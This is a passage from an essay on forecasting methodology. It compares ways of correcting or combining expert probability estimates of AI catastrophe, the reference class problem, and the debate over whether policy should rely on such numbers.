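A factor below 1 pulls the forecast towards the anchor, and a factor above 1 pushes it away. With a factor of 0.7 and an anchor of 50%, the log odds of a 5% forecast move from −2.94 to −2.06, which is a probability of 11%. With the same factor and an anchor of 0.1%, whose log odds are −6.91, they move to −4.13, or 1.6%. Like the fallback in the mixture rule, the anchor determines whether the estimate rises or falls.

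The two methods still give different answers when they move the same proportion of the way:

| Correction to a 5% estimate | Towards 0.1% | Towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture rule, r = 30% | 3.5% | 18.5% |
| Log odds, γ = 0.7 | 1.6% | 11% |

The log-odds method gives lower results in both columns because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to averaging log odds because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three rival outcomes and 25% to each of the others, averaging log odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The mixture rule is the natural choice when a judgment may be completely worthless, but log odds make more sense when a forecaster exaggerates consistently.

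Only a group's past forecasts could show how much it exaggerates. For each of the forecasts that 99 experts made for the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017, Han and Budescu found the factor that would have given the best score once the answer was known. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for economic growth and 0.73 for unemployment. So 0.7 isn't an absurd figure for experts, but the best factor varied widely. In the first quarter of 2001, it was 0.62 for one person's inflation forecast and 3.91 for another's. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* reports factors well below 1 for several methods of predicting whether psychology and social science results would replicate, but closer to 1 in economics. Nobody has a comparable factor for AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe.

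### Why a reversal rate can't simply replace r

Entering medicine's 40% reversal rate as r would be a mistake, even if the rate came from a fair sample of expert beliefs.

A reversal rate measures how often yes-or-no claims turned out to be false. If claims of a certain kind fail 40% of the time, a new one has a 60% chance of being true. We don't need a fallback for the cases where it fails, because its opposite is then true. In the mixture rule, r is the chance that a stated probability is uninformative, which is different from the chance that a claim is false.

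The rule can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions worse. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events and 60 of them happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone counting misses would find 40 errors and enter 40% as r. With a fallback of 50%, the rule would then lower the forecaster's next 60% to 56%.

A stated probability already includes some of the expert's doubt. An AI researcher might say 5% because the arguments for a catastrophe seem 90% likely to be wrong and, if they are right, people have a 50% chance of preventing it. A listener who then discounts the 5% because experts' arguments often fail may be counting the same doubt twice. Doctors usually recommend a treatment without stating a probability, so a listener who uses a reversal rate to discount their advice is adding doubt that the advice left out.

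We wouldn't need r if we had a record of how often events happened when AI researchers gave them a particular probability. If events they rated at 5% had happened 10.9% of the time, we could replace their 5% with 10.9%, as Dawid's listener does with rain forecasts. That single frequency wouldn't determine both r and the fallback, because an r of 13% with a fallback of 50% would fit it as well as an r of about 6% with a fallback of 100%.

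Reversal rates are still some reason not to set r at zero, because they show that a whole profession can rely on bad evidence for decades. But we can't infer from them whether r should be 5% or 50% for a probability that researchers gave in a survey.

### Mistakes that experts share

A large survey protects less against individual mistakes when the experts rely on the same argument. If ten experts each had an independent 40% chance of being unreliable, the chance that all ten were unreliable would be about one in 10,000. If they all relied on one argument, so that they were all reliable or all unreliable together, that chance would be 40%.

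The same thing happens with the size of errors. Suppose n experts make equally large errors on average, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ² is the variance of one expert's error. Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.3, the average answer of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the survey's first extinction question would be only about as accurate as the average of three independent experts. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody can measure the real correlation without knowing the true risk.

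If two independent safety arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only one in a million. The physicists who studied black holes at the LHC combined arguments in this way. They argued that any black holes should evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of dense stars under bombardment by cosmic rays would rule out the dangerous kinds. But if two arguments depend on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000.

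Shared evidence also affects what we should conclude when experts agree. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined estimate should still be two thirds. If they saw different flips that both came up heads, it should be three quarters.

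When experts have separate evidence, their average forecast is usually too cautious, so we should push it away from the starting point, which is the opposite of discounting it. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that the starting point should be the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the correction should raise the forecast, even though it is below 50%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested this on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions whose answer was yes, gave a Brier score of 0.106. Pushing them away from 50% gave 0.111, and leaving the average log odds unchanged gave 0.116. The 36% was known only after the questions resolved, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

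The post recommends a factor of about 1.73 for large groups. Applied to the AI researchers' 5%, it would give 49% with a starting point of 0.1%, and 0.6% with a starting point of 50%. The 49% looks absurd, but it would make sense if all the researchers had started at 0.1% and each had found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 5%.

The AI researchers in the survey almost certainly didn't have independent information. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that shared information reduces how much more extreme we should make an average forecast, and can even mean that we should make it less extreme. They say this is common in practice because experts often have similar training and use similar models. Many of the surveyed researchers have probably read the same arguments about risk, since they publish in the same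 few places.

Experts who disagree can still share a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and AI experts gave very different estimates of extinction risk, but both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so averaging their forecasts couldn't have corrected the error.

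## Which past record is the right comparison for AI?

People usually get a fallback probability by comparing AI with something in the past, but AI resembles many things, and their records are very different.

Suppose an insurer wants the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. In an invented set of records, 45% of smokers her age and 80% of marathon runners do. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but there may be just three of them, and the narrowest class contains only her. The insurer can't tell from the records which figure to use, because each is correct for some group she belongs to.

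Choosing a past record to compare with AI raises the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that versions of the problem affect every way of defining probability he considers, including as a person's degree of belief, though many philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as a frequency. So an AI researcher can't avoid the problem by calling a 5% estimate a personal judgment.

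Scott Alexander offers two reference classes for AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a base rate of about 0%. But about a dozen times, one species of human or human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his count the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

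Both figures are less certain than they look. A hundred inventions without an extinction are compatible with a rate of up to about 3% per invention, which isn't far below the AI researchers' 5%. The count also had to be zero, because nobody would be left to count after an extinction. Some of the older ancestral species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than died out.

### The case against using any number

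Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in an essay for AI as Normal Technology that governments shouldn't base policy on any estimate of extinction risk from AI. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory that implies the probability, or a record of good judgment, and they argue that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's car insurance example, two sensible ways of classifying a driver might give accident risks that differ by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

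A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates based on the assumption that a human-level machine needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help to estimate the chance of losing control.

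Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record of a forecaster's predictions could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

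The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Someone could collect 800 forecasts of rare events and measure this kind of skill. But a forecaster who did well on rare floods and plane crashes might still be bad at judging AI, which brings back the reference class problem.

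Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to circles that worry about extinction. Some scoring rules add to the bias. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million risk loses almost nothing, so an unsure forecaster does best to lean high. They mention reasons to lean low but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for a government, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

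Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to catastrophes.

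### Can policy do without a probability?

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, objects that everyone, including Narayanan and Kapoor, already makes forecasts about AI. Calling a risk negligible is a forecast, and so is saying that restrictions would increase it.

The assumption is hard to avoid. Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The precaution is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower, even if no one writes down a number.

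Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments shouldn't decide only by weighing harms. They think a state owes the people it restricts a justification that reasonable people can't reject, and that a guess doesn't provide one. This is a strong argument against a burdensome ban that rests on a survey median, but a weaker one against precautions that impose little burden, which governments adopt all the time on thin evidence.

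Another reply is that governments already have to plan for dangers without a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials must judge whether a conflict could turn nuclear. The Metaculus reply also cites the site's forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. This is a single success, on a question about the next few weeks, and forecasters could follow news of the Russian build-up. It shows that numerical forecasts can be useful for an unusual event, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of extinction.

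Refusing to use numbers also tends to favour whatever people are already doing. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that AI will be fine, but one of their readers objected that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that policies should help whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

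Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a more practical case for numbers in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. A published estimate, even a wrong one, gives them something to disagree with.

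### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they estimate from similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from how the particular thing works. Kahneman and Tversky made the original case for the outside view, which they called the external approach, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. One reason is that each possible delay seems unlikely. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying a building, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will.

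Collins recounts in *The outside view* that a colleague on Kahneman's textbook project gave a forecast as optimistic as everyone else's. Moments later, Kahneman asked him how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that their own team was slightly below average. The book took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) write in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people strongly tend to see their own problem as unique, which is a reason to be suspicious when someone says that no past case applies to AI.

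The outside view doesn't mean ignoring the expert. Suppose an editor predicts that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, when books of that type sell 4,000 on average. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move the forecast to:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

This has the same form as the mixture rule, with the class average as the fallback, weighted at 0.4. A publisher can look up average sales and check how often the editor is right, but for AI catastrophe people have to guess both.

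Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, and that experts then have to rely on what they know about the case itself. Sometimes a forecaster can avoid this difficulty by predicting a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which new technology projects exceed their budgets can be compared, even though the costs themselves may have little in common.

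The argument from consensus reversals likewise uses how often experts are wrong in place of how often machines wipe out their makers. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an early mailing-list exchange, one writer proposed collecting every prediction of an event supposedly unlike anything before it and counting how many came true. Another replied that if the reference class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up" and call it an outside view. The count would still be some evidence about people who make such predictions, but it would depend heavily on who compiled the list, as it did with false alarms about technology.

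Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had compared the idea that self-improving AI would transform the world to religious prophecies of a new age, and dismissed it because none of those had come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared self-improving AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought much faster growth, and concluded that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He called this reference class tennis, and pointed out that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

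Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when a new case is as similar to past cases as they are to each other. For example, students who plan to finish an essay ten days early but always finish one day early will probably finish one day early again. He sees no such set of past cases for AI. In a later exchange with Hanson under the post, a commenter adds that people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, then present it as neutral evidence.

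Hanson replied that the two views differ only in degree. Someone who reasons about how an AI would improve itself also uses general ideas, such as "intelligence", and should show that those ideas have led to good predictions before. This is a fair demand, because past predictions based on inside views can be checked too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, and that this at least cancels out the extra trust he might deserve for his long study of AI risk.

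Forecasting AI risk requires both an outside view and an inside view. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander agrees that the record of harmless technologies is a reason to start from a low probability. But he thinks AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting past technologies can't settle the probability. Explaining why the two differ requires describing what AI does, which is an inside view.

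### Comparing the records

We can make the choice less arbitrary by deciding which features matter before looking at the base rates. Kahneman and Tversky put the steps in this order too, choosing the class first and estimating its outcomes second. These are the main records, compared on five features:

| Record | When experts learn the outcome | What settles the question | What experts stated | Experts' financial interest | Precedents |
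|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practices | After a trial, sometimes decades later | Randomised trial | Recommendation | Common | Many |
| Mathematical conjectures | Often after decades | Proof | Factual claim | Small | Many |
| Energy costs | Within years | Market prices | Range | Common | A long trend |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | After 5 to 25 years | What countries declare | Probability | Small | A few |
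| Dangers of new technologies | Often after decades | Accidents or illness, unless precautions prevent them | Usually a warning or a reassurance | Often large | Few |
| AI test scores | Within months | Published scores | Number | Large at AI companies | A short trend |
| Extinction from AI | Too late to learn from it | Only the event itself | Probability | Large at AI companies | None |

Medicine is a poor match for AI on almost every feature. Doctors recommend treatments that resemble earlier ones, and researchers can test them in randomised trials. Those trials make it possible to measure how often medical recommendations are reversed, but nobody can run a trial to test whether AI would cause extinction.

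Experts learn to judge their own uncertainty through feedback. Kahneman and Tversky note that weather forecasters avoid the usual overconfidence when they give ranges for the next day's temperature, and credit this to repetition and quick results. Researchers can learn this way from forecasting AI test scores, but not from forecasting extinction.

The hazards of earlier technologies are a better match. As with AI, experts had to judge how dangerous something was, often with little experience of it and while the companies that made it had a lot to lose. But this record doesn't give a usable base rate, because the share of false alarms in the best-known list of disputed warnings could be anywhere from an eighth to almost two thirds. The harm was also different. Asbestos, for example, killed people over many years, which left time to correct the mistake.

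Different past records can inform different parts of the question. Forecasts of test scores and technology costs are relevant to when powerful AI will arrive. The hazard cases are relevant to whether companies will play down the danger, and political forecasts to how governments will respond. No record covers whether people could regain control of a machine much more intelligent than they are.

Unfortunately, much of the disagreement is about the parts with the worst records. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, Karger said, 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The researchers looked for questions with answers by 2030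 that might bring the groups together, but expected even the best to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics mostly expected any disaster to take longer, rather than assuming that AI is harmless. A count of harmless past inventions can't show how long it would take.

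### Whom to trust instead

Experts' past errors don't by themselves justify trusting someone else instead, because the replacement may be worse.

If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would favor superforecasters over AI experts, because research has found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. Most of that research covers short-term political questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters are the natural choice if the world carries on much as before, but that specialists may be better if it is changing so fast that only people close to the technology can follow it.

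There is little evidence that either the superforecasters or the experts can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk. Both groups may also have been unrepresentative. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than most. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks. Karger warns against assuming the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or too low.

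Trend models have a good record on costs and test scores, and they were hard to beat in the tournament. They can help estimate when an AI system will be able to do a certain job. But there is no trend in extinctions to extend, so estimating the risk of extinction still requires human judgment.

The public did much worse than either group of forecasters in the tournament, which is a reason not to use the public's estimates. People who would suffer from a disaster or a ban should still have a say in how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on values as well as facts.

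Other disciplines are more relevant to particular parts of the question. Economists study how quickly businesses adopt new tools, which matters because the tournament's two groups disagreed about this almost as much as about extinction. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. But Karger, an economist, points out that economists still disagree about why some countries grew quickly in the past. Safety engineers know how complex systems fail, but none has worked on a system that might resist repair.

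A good reason to prefer one of these sources would be that it has outperformed AI researchers on questions similar to the disputed one. By that test, trend models deserve some weight on the pace of progress, but no source deserves much weight on whether a loss of control would be permanent.

Karger suggests checking whether a policy looks worthwhile under both groups' estimates, which avoids having to choose which group to trust. The $100 billion precaution is worthwhile at either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 or the AI experts' 3%. If it cost $500 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were above 1%, so the decision would depend on which group the government believed.
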